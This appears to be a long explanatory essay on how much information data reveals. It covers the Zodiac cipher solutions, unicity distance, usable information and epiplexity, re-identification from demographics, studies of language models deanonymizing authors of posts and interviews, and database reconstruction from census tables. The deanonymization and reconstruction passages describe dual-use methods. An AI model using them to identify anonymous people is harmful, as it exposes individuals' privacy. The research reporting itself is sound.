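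The second cipher looked similar, with 63 different symbols in 20 rows of 17, but the key to the first one produced only gibberish. Computers later made ciphers like the first easy to solve. A program starts with a random key, changes it a little at a time and looks for changes that make the text more like English. Jarl Van Eycke, a Belgian programmer, wrote one called AZdecrypt that can solve 200 such ciphers a second and fails on fewer than one in a hundred. Its failure on the second cipher was therefore perhaps 100 times more likely if Zodiac had done something else as well than if he had used only the first method. He might have rearranged the letters, ruined the message by mistake or written nonsense.

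In 2015 Van Eycke and a forum member called daikon independently found that pairs of symbols 19 places apart repeated 37 times in the cipher, more than pairs at any other distance. Pairs of neighbouring symbols repeated 25 times, not much more than the average of 20 for random shuffles of the cipher. With about 170 distances to try, one might stand out by chance. But if Zodiac had rearranged the message, that would also explain the repeats, because the letters of common pairs such as TH would have ended up 19 places apart.

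Sam Blake, an Australian mathematician, worked with David Oranchak, an American programmer, on rearrangements that read the grid diagonally. In a grid 17 columns wide, moving 19 places goes one row down and two columns across. Blake's own account, Wolfram's *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer’s 340-Character Cipher* (2021), puts the number of candidate rearrangements at about 156 trillion. So the team concentrated on ones that were easy to write out by hand. In December 2020 Blake and Oranchak began running 655,088 of them through AZdecrypt. Within a day, one produced the phrases "hope you are", "trying to catch me" and "the gas chamber" amid a lot of gibberish.

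Oranchak told Virginia Tech (2021) that words like "killing" and "victims" easily appear by chance, and that he used to get very excited about them. But these phrases were longer and sounded like Zodiac's letters. Oranchak took the first nine rows, which this rearrangement treated as a separate block, and fixed the three phrases in place. That gave the letters for 27 of the 63 symbols, and AZdecrypt quickly found the rest.

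The text was now almost entirely readable. The writer denied being the man on "the TV show" and claimed not to fear the gas chamber. Seventeen days before Zodiac posted the cipher, somebody using his name had phoned a live television programme and said he didn't want to go to the gas chamber. AZdecrypt used no information about the programme, so the match was good independent evidence that the solution was correct.

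The other rows stayed garbled until Van Eycke worked out that Zodiac had skipped a symbol in row 15 and left two words out of the rearrangement. Because of such mistakes, AZdecrypt had found nothing when Van Eycke tried nearly the right rearrangement in May 2020. The FBI confirmed the solution on 11 December. The message does not contain Zodiac's name.

### How much text settles a key

According to Shannon, whether a different key could turn the same symbols into another equally readable message depends on *redundancy*, the part of a message that could be predicted from the rest. If all 26 letters were equally common and unrelated to their neighbours, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. In ordinary English a letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because readers can often guess it from what comes before. The redundancy is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter.

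There are 26ⁿ strings of n letters, which is 2^(4.7n), and only about 2^(1.5n) of them read as English. A wrong key turns the cipher into what is in effect a random string, so the probability that it produces English is about 2^(−3.2n). If the key has an entropy of H bits, there are 2^H equally probable keys, and the expected number of wrong keys that produce English is about

2^(H − 3.2n).

This falls to 1 when n = H/3.2. Shannon called that length the *unicity distance*:

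unicity distance = entropy of the key ÷ redundancy per letter.

Each letter provides 3.2 bits of evidence for the right key over a wrong one, and the unicity distance is the number of letters needed to single out one key.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with its own symbol. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key has an entropy of 88 bits. The unicity distance is therefore 88/3.2, or about 28 letters. With 40 letters, the expected number of wrong solutions is about one trillionth.

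In Zodiac's long cipher, each of 63 symbols could stand for any of 26 letters. That makes 26⁶³ possible keys, or 296 bits, and a unicity distance of about 93 letters. Even Blake's 156 trillion candidate rearrangements add only 47 bits, which raises the unicity distance by about 15 letters. But the unicity distance does not measure how hard a key is to find. The rearrangement held up codebreakers for 51 years because nobody thought of the right one, or tried it properly.

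Von zur Gathen's *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* also allows for Zodiac's mistakes. He assumes up to 25 wrong, missing or extra letters anywhere in the text, which adds 244 bits, far more than the 22 bits he gives for dividing the grid into sections and rearranging them. His total is 563 bits, and he puts the unicity distance at no more than 152 symbols. This is probably too low, because he counts log₂ 63 bits for every symbol, although part of that reflects Zodiac's free choice among symbols for the same letter and provides no evidence about the key. Counting log₂ 26 instead, with his other figures unchanged, gives about 232, still well below the cipher's 340 symbols.

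Many rejected solutions fail the same calculation. In 1986 Robert Graysmith, a former cartoonist at one of the newspapers Zodiac wrote to, published a solution that relied on rearranging letters freely. There are 340! ways to order 340 letters, so free rearrangement can add as much as 2,374 bits to the key, while the redundancy of 340 letters is only 1,088 bits. A solver with that much freedom can produce many different messages. FBI analysts concluded that Graysmith had forced his solution and that almost any random selection of words could be made to look as logical.

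### Thirteen symbols and a name

In a letter of 20 April 1970, Zodiac wrote "My name is", followed by 13 symbols. There are eight different symbols: one appears three times, three appear twice and four appear once. *Z13 Reality Check* (2026) shows that if each symbol stands for one letter, the 1st and 12th letters must be the same, and so must the 3rd and 11th, the 8th and 13th, and the 5th, 7th and 9th.

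Comparing the message's 13 symbols with the 28 letters that a simple substitution needs is a little unfair, because most of the 88 bits in that key concern letters that don't occur in the message. If each of the eight distinct symbols could stand for any letter, the key has only 38 bits. Dividing that by 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter gives 12, so by this measure 13 symbols would be just enough.

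They aren't enough in practice, because the figure of 3.2 bits applies to running text. A letter carries only 1.5 bits when the reader has seen plenty of text, but the first letter carries about 4. According to von zur Gathen, Shannon's experiments put the entropy of a letter at between 1.3 and 2.2 bits when the reader knows the five letters before it. Readers don't have enough context to guess well for much of a 13-letter string. Names are harder to guess, since a first name says little about the surname and the spelling of either follows few rules. Most readers can fill the gap in "trying to cat_h me", but "Mar_in" could be Martin, Marvin or Marlin.

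Cipher Mysteries' *Zodiac Killer's Z13 cipher meets Z340 cipher* (2017) lists invented names that fit the Z13 cipher, including Gary Lyle Large, Laura Catapult and Clara Cataract. All three repeat letters where the cipher repeats symbols, although each uses at least two symbols for the same letter, as Zodiac did in both of his solved ciphers.

As a rough estimate, if letters occur independently and with their usual English frequencies, about one 13-letter string in 660,000 has the right repeats, so a list of 10 million possible names of that length would contain about 15 that fit. But Zodiac often misspelled words, perhaps on purpose. The long cipher has about one wrong letter in 31, and at that rate a 13-letter name has about a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake. Allowing one wrong letter raises the number of names that fit from about 15 to more than a thousand.

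Oranchak and colleagues write that people have proposed many thousands of solutions and that no known test can show which, if any, is right. The same is true of a 32-symbol cipher that Zodiac sent in June 1970. It is longer than 28 letters, but it has 29 different symbols, so its key has 136 bits and its unicity distance is about 43 letters.

The most publicized recent solution comes from Alex Baber, an independent investigator who used AI software. According to Fox News' *Zodiac Killer may be tied to Black Dahlia case after ‘code cracked’*, he reads the 13 symbols as "Marvin Merrill", which he says was an alias of a suspect in a 1947 murder. *Z13 Reality Check*, whose author promotes a different suspect, objects that the name does not have the right repeats. The name breaks all four rules. But Baber assumes that Zodiac also rearranged the letters, using a grid of two rows and seven columns.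 Zodiac had rearranged the long cipher too, though in a different way.

If any rearrangement is allowed, only the letter counts have to match. Marvin Merrill matches, with three Rs, two each of M, I and L, and four letters that occur once. William Harris and William Martin also match. Such repeats can be placed among 13 positions in 900,900 ways, and allowing any rearrangement makes all of them acceptable instead of just one. Baber's grid allows far fewer rearrangements, but he could choose the grid, the way of reading it and the name. Mallick (2026), in *Cipher discovery sparks claim Zodiac Killer may be behind two historic murders*, reported in April that there was no official confirmation.

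Halk TV's *Zodiac dosyasında deprem* describes a further claim that the same name is hidden in the last 18 symbols of Zodiac's first cipher, which the Hardens' key decodes as nonsense. Ed Giorgio, a former head of codemaking and codebreaking at the US National Security Agency, said coincidence was less likely because two independent codes gave the same name. That would be a good argument if the second search had started without the name. The researchers removed some letters as filler, and there are 8,568 ways to remove five letters from 18, so someone who already had a 13-letter name in mind would have many chances to find it. Zodiac's own worksheets, if found, would be much better evidence.

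### Two kinds of unreadable message

Some ciphers have an infinite unicity distance. The *one-time pad* uses a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. The sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. If the result is XQKRB, the key FECYU decrypts it to SMITH, and the key OCXNJ decrypts it to JONES. Every five-letter message has exactly one key that produces XQKRB, and all keys are equally probable. The likelihood ratio between any two five-letter messages is therefore 1, and the ciphertext reveals only the message's length.

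A longer message does not help, because each letter adds 4.7 bits of new key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy. Even a superintelligence could not read such a message from the ciphertext alone. But if the sender uses the same key twice, the two messages together have 6.4 bits of redundancy for every 4.7 bits of key, so enough text can determine both. This mistake let American codebreakers read parts of some Soviet messages from the 1940s.

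Most modern ciphers use a short key for a great deal of text. AES, a standard encryption method, often has a key of 128 bits. Computers usually store each character of English text as eight bits. If each character carries only about 1.5 bits of information, the other 6.5 bits are redundant, and the unicity distance is 128/6.5, or about 20 characters. In principle, one line of an encrypted email is therefore enough to determine the key.

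But the key is hard to find, because there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all, and no known method is fast enough to make the search feasible. This shows much more clearly than the discovery of gravity does that a reasoner with enough data can still lack the time to make an inference.

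Shannon proved that a properly used one-time pad cannot be broken, but nobody has proved that AES has no fast solution. Cryptographers trust AES mainly because decades of attempts to break it have failed. A superintelligence might find a method they missed, so the strength of AES is only moderately good evidence about what one could not do.

### Usable information

To anyone without the key, an email encrypted with AES and one encrypted with a one-time pad look equally random. Their mutual information with the original emails is very different, because mutual information is defined for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who could break AES but not a one-time pad. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a version that depends on what the reasoner can compute.

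Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reasoner. Given data x, a method f assigns a probability f\[x\](y) to each possible value y of the hidden fact. The average of −log₂ f\[x\](y) measures the method's remaining uncertainty in bits, with a penalty for misplaced confidence. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average that the methods in V can reach with the data, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is the improvement:

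I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

V must include the option of ignoring the data, so the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals the mutual information.

Suppose an intercepted page orders either an attack or a retreat, with equal probability. Without the page, the reasoner's uncertainty is 1 bit. If the page is encrypted and no method in V can break the cipher, the best prediction remains 50 per cent for each, so the usable information is 0. Once somebody decrypts the page, a method that can read English predicts the order with certainty, and the usable information is 1 bit.

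Xu and colleagues use RSA as an example, a system with a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for decrypting them. The public key determines the private key, but with large keys the calculation takes far too long. Someone who already has the public key and then receives the private one therefore gains the result of a calculation they could not have done themselves, but no information in Shannon's sense.

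Xu and colleagues say that this violates the data-processing inequality, the rule that calculation cannot increase mutual information. More exactly, the inequality still holds for mutual information, but usable information does not obey a similar rule. The encrypted and decrypted pages each have 1 bit of mutual information with the order. Decryption raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit but cannot raise it further. As long as V includes the correct probabilities for someone without the data, no method in V can gain more from the decrypted page than an unlimited reasoner could. The inequality limits that reasoner to the information in the encrypted page.

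The first nine rows of Zodiac's long cipher show the same thing on a smaller scale. They contain 153 symbols, more than the 93 needed to settle the substitution once the symbols are in the right order. But AZdecrypt could not solve them without help when it used six-letter sequences to measure how closely text resembled English, so Oranchak had to fix the three phrases in place first. Oranchak and colleagues later found that the program could solve the rows without this help if it used sequences of seven letters or more, which let it use more of the information in the same nine rows.

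### Epiplexity

Usable information is always about a particular fact, such as whether the order is to attack. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does not require choosing a particular fact. The measure, *epiplexity*, is the amount of structure that a reasoner with limited computing power can learn from data.

Consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data sets X and runs within a time limit T. Let |P| be its length in bits. The best program, P\*, is the one that makes the following total as small as possible:

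|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities. A longer program is worthwhile only if it reduces this term by more than the length it adds. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, |P\*|. The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that still looks random to the reasoner.

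A long string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign even odds to every flip. Endlessly alternating zeros and ones have little of either. The output of a secure random-number generator looks like the coin flips. If the generator stretches a 128-bit starting value into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, but to a reasoner who can't break the generator, it has nearly a million bits of apparent randomness and almost nothing to learn.

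In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata like the one in Yudkowsky's story. They took random rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and applied a fixed rule 48 times. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row and the rule determine the final row, so an unlimited reasoner who knew both would have no uncertainty about the final row.

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the row is the starting row shifted 48 places, and the models learned this quickly. Both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, a cell's new value also depends on the cell itself and its right neighbour, and the models made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was as high as possible, and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the models kept improving slowly with more computation. They could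 not predict some of the final row, but they learned much more structure than under the other two rules.

The result for rule 30 needs some caution. Applying the rule 48 times to 64 cells takes only 3,072 updates, far less computing than training a language model, so a short program could predict the final row perfectly. Under the formal definition, the row's time-bounded entropy should then be close to zero for any reasonable time limit. Finzi and colleagues could not search all possible programs, so they estimated both quantities from neural networks. Their figures show what these networks learned from examples, and a better learning method might have found the rule.

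Running rule 30 backwards is a better comparison with codebreaking, because mathematicians believe it is much harder than running the rule forwards. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied the rule only eight times. The models learned to predict the final row from the first as well as is theoretically possible. But they fell short of the best possible score at recovering the first row from the final one, even though the mutual information between the two rows is the same in both directions.

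## Identifying people from a few facts

A text can identify its writer even if, like Zodiac's solved messages, it does not contain his name. Facts that seem harmless one at a time, such as a town, a birthday and a job, may together fit only one person. But to find that person's name, a reader needs another record that links it to the same facts.

### Thirty-three bits

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If each fact about a person rules out half of the remaining candidates, 33 facts leave about one, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. Each halving is one bit of information, so singling out one living person takes about 33 bits. Most facts provide more than one bit. A birthday provides about 8.5, since one person in 365 shares it. Living in a particular town of 8,000 people provides about 20.

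Thirty-three bits are only just enough. If N other people might fit the facts and the facts provide b bits, the expected number who fit by chance is N/2^b, and the probability that nobody else fits is about

e^(−N/2^b).

With 33 bits that is only 38 per cent. Seven more bits raise it above 99 per cent.

The bits from separate facts add up only if the facts are independent. Somebody who already knows that a person's name is Mary learns almost nothing from her sex. Facts can also reveal more in combination than the sum of their separate bits. In 1990, most residents of one Chicago postal district belonged to a retirement community, and fewer than 12 were under 65. Many Americans were 36, but knowing that a resident of this district was 36 would have narrowed the field to fewer than 12 people.

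### ZIP code, birth date and sex

That example comes from Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist who studied the hospital records that many American states were releasing in the 1990s. The states removed patients' names, but the records often still gave the ZIP code (the American postal code), birth date and sex. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three facts with each voter's name and address, so anyone could match the two. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her laboratory, her earliest example was William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, whose medical information she found this way.

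Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex was probably unique for 87 per cent of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. With 365 birthdays, a lifetime of 76 years and two sexes, there are 55,480 possible combinations of birth date and sex. The country had 29,343 ZIP codes, with an average of 8,466 residents each. If every combination were equally likely, a person would share theirs with 0.15 others in the same ZIP code on average, and the probability of sharing it with nobody would be e^(−0.15), or 86 per cent.

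The same calculation works in bits. The ZIP code provides 14.8 bits, the birth date another 14.8 and sex 1, which makes 30.6. Singling out one of 248 million people takes 27.9, so there are 2.7 bits to spare. (John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives a slightly lower total of 29.7 bits.)

The match between 86 and 87 per cent is a coincidence, however, because Sweeney used a different method. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24, for instance, there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. She counted everyone in a group as probably unique if it had no more people than combinations, and nobody otherwise.

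Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got much lower figures: 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. He calculated how many people would have a birth date to themselves. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a year of birth, the chance that none of the others has a given person's birthday is

(364/365)^(n − 1).

For a group of 10 that is 98 per cent, and for a group of 200 it is 58 per cent.

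Golle wrote that he could not explain the gap between his estimate and Sweeney's, but he speculated that part of it came from the 1990 census, which did not directly tabulate its full data by ZIP code. Sweeney's rule probably explains most of the gap. She based the rule on the pigeonhole principle, by which at least two people must share a combination when there are more people than combinations. But some people are likely to share a combination even when there are far more combinations than people, just as two children in a school class often have the same birthday.

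In one of her own examples, a ZIP code on a campus of the State University of New York had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24. Because that is more than 4,380, she counted none of them as unique, although by Golle's reasoning about 34 per cent would have been. With 300 fewer residents, she would have counted all of them as unique, while the true share would have risen only to about 37 per cent. Most groups were below the limit, so the rule made her overall estimate too high.

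The rough calculation is also too high because most people live in ZIP codes much larger than average. Suppose one ZIP code has 1,000 residents and another has 16,000. The average is 8,500, and in a ZIP code of that size 86 per cent of people would be unique. But 16 out of every 17 people live in the larger one, where only 75 per cent are unique, so the overall figure is 76 per cent. Golle found that the typical American under 50 belonged to a group of about 200 people with the same ZIP code, sex and year of birth, which suggests a ZIP code of nearly 30,000 residents. A calculation on John D. Cook's site that assumes 25,000 residents gives about 64 per cent, close to Golle's result.

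People are much easier to identify from their full date of birth than from the month and year alone. Golle found that ZIP code, sex and year of birth were unique for only 0.2 per cent of Americans. Adding the month, which provides 3.6 bits of information, raised this to 4.2 per cent, and adding the day, which provides another 4.9 bits, raised it to 63.3 per cent. People who are not unique may still be easy to identify. When Golle replaced the ZIP code with the county, the combination of county, sex and full date of birth was unique for only 14.8 per cent of people, but 43.6 per cent were in groups of five or fewer. One more fact, such as a rough description of their work, would identify many of them.

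### From unique to named

Even if a combination of facts fits only one person, it doesn't give that person's name. Sweeney later tested how often she could find the name, using volunteers who had put their genetic data in the Personal Genome Project. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that 579 of the 1,130 volunteers she reviewed had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. She compared these with voter lists and other public records and named 241 of the 579, or 42 per cent. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

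More than half of these volunteers remained unnamed. Some presumably shared their three facts with somebody else, but others must have been missing from the records Sweeney used. A voter list leaves out anyone who has not registered.

Behaviour can identify people as well as demographic facts can. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues cite two well-known examples in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). In 2006, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four time-stamped locations were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile-phone dataset.

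The second result is less surprising when measured in bits. In a data set of a million people, making 95 per cent of them unique would take about 24 bits, or six for each of the four records. Each record would only have to narrow the population to one person in 64, and most places at most hours hold a far smaller share than that. Like Sweeney's 87 per cent, the 95 per cent is the share of people who are unique in the data, not the share whom anyone has named.

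### Language models and ordinary writing

These studies used data already arranged in columns, such as dates, ratings and coordinates. Ordinary writing can contain just as many facts about its author, but until recently a person had to read it to find them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could find them instead.

The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from descriptions of what the users had written, then asked an AI system with web access to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest.

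Two measures describe such a result. *Precision* is the share of the names the system gives that are correct, here 226 out of 251, or 90 per cent. *Recall* is the share of people in the test whom the system names correctly, here 226 out of 338, or 67 per cent. Both are needed to judge a system, because one that answers only when it is nearly certain can have high precision and very low recall.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the system on real interviews with scientists about how they use AI. The company Anthropic had published 125 of these after removing some identifying details. The system proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, which gives a precision of 82 per cent and a recall of 27 per cent. They had no list of the true names, so they checked the matches by hand, and they acknowledge that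 nobody can fully verify the result.

The Hacker News figures probably overstate the risk to an ordinary anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues note that people who link to their LinkedIn pages may never have cared about staying anonymous, so they were probably much easier to identify than most. They expect the system to correctly identify a smaller share of other accounts, but see no reason why it would give wrong names more often.

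Even if they are right about that, precision would fall too. The system gave wrong names for 7.4 per cent of the Hacker News users. If it did the same for a more careful group and named only 10 per cent of them correctly, 10 out of every 17.4 names would be right, a precision of 57 per cent. Somebody who relied on the published 90 per cent would accuse the wrong person far more often than they expected.

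Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also have recognized. The main change was that identifying someone became cheaper and faster. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, whereas a person might have needed hours. This matters a great deal for privacy, because many people have relied on nobody taking the trouble to identify them, but it is not evidence that the models can extract more from a text than an expert can.

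The language models do extract far more than earlier software. In another test, Lermen and colleagues gave them a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles to match with Hacker News accounts. At 99 per cent precision, a method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1 per cent of the matches and the language models found 45.1 per cent. The accounts contained the same information in both cases, but the older method could use hardly any of it.

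### Invented interviews and real ones

To measure how well such systems work, researchers need texts whose authors they know for certain. Wen and Li (2026) created such texts in *AGENTDOXX*. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives, and who had linked to web pages about themselves. A language model then used facts from those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about using AI at work. Wen and Li removed direct identifiers, including all personal names.

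People could not tell the interviews from real ones. In 300 judgements on a mixture of the two, readers were right 49.3 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a language model with particular settings. The five best identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the people. To find out how much this depended on looking things up, they ran four of the models with and without web search. Search improved precision and recall for all four. Without it, three still identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people, using outside records they had learned from during training.

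Finding the right record seems to have been the hardest part. Once the person appeared in a search result, the models identified them correctly more than 88 per cent of the time. But the people who turned up in searches may also have been the easiest to recognize.

Removing more names from the interviews did not help much. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that at least one model could identify, and masked the names of people, organizations, places and the like. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of them. This figure combines the successes of all the models and covers only interviews that were identifiable before the masking. It suggests that the description of a person's career often contains many more bits than are needed to identify them, so enough remain after the most obvious ones are deleted. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better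 and halved the models' average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and ignored them.

The results for real interviews were much weaker. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, including those with scientists, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. More people may be identifiable, because the researchers had no list of names to check against and counted only matches that passed several rounds of verification.

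The difference between 3.4 and 48 per cent probably comes mostly from how Wen and Li chose the people. Everyone in the invented interviews had a public page, and the interviews repeated facts from it. Many of the real interviewees may have no such page, or may have said nothing that appears on it. The 48 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate only for people who have a public profile and talk freely about their work.

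### The unsigned sketchbook

In November 2026 Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University, described a more welcome identification in his newsletter, *Generative History*. Yale University owns an unsigned sketchbook from 1808 that records a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a trading post on Lake Superior, and back. unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026) reports that 34 of the sketchbook's 84 pages have drawings or watercolours, some of them the only surviving pictures of places destroyed a few years later. Only three of the drawings are dated.

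Humphries came across the sketchbook in 2022 and spent many hours trying to find out who made it. Hundreds of boats took the same route every year, so the artist could have been any of several thousand travellers. Singling out one person among 4,000 takes only 12 bits, and a few dated drawings could easily provide that many if somebody had a list of where each traveller was on each day, but no such list exists. Most of the documents from the period have disappeared, and many of the rest are untranscribed handwritten pages scattered across dozens of archives. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* quotes Humphries's explanation to readers that, without a name, it was "almost impossible to know where to start looking".

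Humphries gave images of the sketchbook to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI language model he was testing before its release, and mentioned two possible artists. After 22 minutes the model rejected both and suggested Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot (1780–1875), a French aristocrat whose family had fled the Revolution. Chabot had become a British army officer and spent most of 1808 in Canada. Humphries had never heard of Chabot and, according to Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric*, at first thought the answer too unlikely to be right.

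The model had used the dated drawings to rule out Humphries's two candidates and then searched published diaries and letters. One useful source was the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a fur merchant in Montreal. Centrum.cz's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut. Rozhodl jediný zápis* reports that on 6 June 1808 Frobisher noted Chabot's departure from Lachine, just outside the city. One of the drawings shows a waterfall at what is now Ottawa, farther along the route, on 8 June. The model also found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by Juliette Reboul, on French aristocratic families in exile, that mentioned a travel diary by Chabot. (Nobody can be sure that this is exactly how the model reached its answer, since part of the account comes from its own explanation.)

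Humphries checked the name against the diary by ordering a copy of the microfilm from Cleveland State University and comparing it with the sketchbook. The handwriting matched the captions, and the route matched the dated drawings. *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) describes the most specific match. On 18 June 1808, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch, then described the view of Fort St Joseph that appears on one of the sketchbook's pages.

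This is strong evidence, but only the handwriting connects the sketchbook to Chabot himself. The dates and places would fit anyone who travelled with him equally well, and a companion might have drawn the same fort from the same spot. Humphries judged the handwriting after the model had given him Chabot's name. A better test would be for an expert to compare the captions with several people's writing without knowing which was Chabot's. Nobody has yet published an independent check, and Yale's catalogue still lists the artist as unknown, although a Yale librarian welcomed the discovery.

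Humphries repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which named the same man after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses, because both models probably drew on many of the same sources. The second attempt suggests that the diary was needed only to confirm the name, not to guess it.

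Humphries thinks a person could have done the same search as the model, but probably would not have. In an interview, he said that the sources contained hundreds of names and that scholars would need years to check them all by hand. A historian of the fur trade would also have little reason to read a thesis about French refugees. Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that the only mention of Chabot that Humphries could find himself was a passing remark in a fur trader's journal about a count who had visited Fort William.

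### What comes from the text and what from the records

Much of the information that identifies a person comes from combining the text with outside records, so it can't be credited to either one alone. In the hospital records, for example, a patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex reveal very little about his name to someone with no other source. His sex rules out about half of all first names and his age makes some of the others more likely, which provides perhaps one or two bits. For someone who also has the Cambridge voter list, with its 54,805 names, the same three facts can provide up to 15.7 bits, enough to single out one voter. The voter list alone reveals nothing about which voter had which illness. Similarly, reading a message encrypted with a one-time pad requires both the encrypted text and the key.

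Even with a complete set of records, a text can identify someone only if it contains enough information to distinguish them from everyone else. Golle found that a 21-year-old man at Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, shared his sex, age and ZIP code with 4,099 others. Someone with those three facts and a full register of the base would have a list of 4,100 names, and would need another 12 bits of information to pick the right one.

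In most of the recent cases, though, the text contained enough facts to identify someone, and the difficulty was finding records to match them. The invented interviews were much easier to identify than the real ones, mainly because each had a matching page on the web. Records other than lists of people can also be useful, since published statistics can help rebuild individual records and maps can help locate a photograph. More records also appear over time, so a text that nobody can identify today may become identifiable later.

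A superintelligence would therefore gain a lot from searching everything people have written, and the sketchbook suggests that current models already gain something from this. It would gain much less from studying one text more closely. From the drawings alone, it could perhaps have worked out where the artist had trained or what language he thought in, but it could not have linked the drawings to the name Chabot unless it had seen that name elsewhere.

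## Rebuilding census records from published tables

The hospital records that Sweeney matched to voters each described one patient. Census agencies mostly publish totals and averages instead, such as the number of women living on a block, to hide information about individuals, but enough totals can determine the records behind them. Computer scientists call working back from published tables to those records *database reconstruction*.

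### Seven people on a block

*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) shows how this works using an invented block with seven residents. An imaginary agency records each resident's age, sex, race (black or white) and marital status. It publishes the figures below and withholds any figure based on one or two people.

| Group | Number | Median age | Mean age |
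|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The three males have a mean age of 44 and a median age of 30. Their ages therefore add up to 3 × 44 = 132, and the youngest and oldest add up to 102. The youngest cannot be over 30, so the possibilities run from 1, 30 and 101 to 30, 30 and 72. That leaves 30 sets of ages out of the 317,750 that Garfinkel and colleagues count. (Both numbers leave out newborns, and the larger one also leaves out sets in which people share an age. With both included, 31 sets remain out of 341,376.) The median and mean together therefore provide about 13 bits of information.

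The rest follows from the other rows by simple arithmetic. The ages of the four black residents add up to 194 and those of the three black females to 110, so the remaining black resident is a man of 84. The males are therefore 18, 30 and 84. The two younger males are white, and the ages of the three white residents add up to 72, so the white woman is 24.

The median age of the three black females is 36, and the other two ages add up to 74. The median age of all black residents is 51, halfway between 36 and 66, so one of the two is 66 and the other is 8. The ages of the four married people add up to 216, and only 30, 36, 66 and 84 give that total.

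The agency withheld the 84-year-old's age because he was the only black man, but a reader can work it out by subtraction from the published figures. If the agency had also withheld the row for black females, only two solutions would fit. If it had instead withheld the rows for females and males, eight solutions would fit, but four of the seven people would appear in all eight. Garfinkel and colleagues solved the full puzzle with a general-purpose program in less than a tenth of a second on a 2013 laptop.

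### The Dinur–Nissim theorem

An agency can make this harder by publishing slightly wrong figures. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how wrong they need to be. Suppose each of n people has a secret dᵢ, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For any group Q, the agency publishes a count a(Q) that is wrong by at most E:

|a(Q) − Σ dᵢ| ≤ E,

where the sum covers everyone in the group. The theorem concerns an attacker who sees the counts for enough randomly chosen groups, somewhat more than n of them in the original proof. If E is much smaller than √n, the attacker can rebuild nearly all the secrets. In symbols, if E = o(√n), the attacker gets only o(n) of them wrong, a share that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The calculation is also fast enough to carry out.

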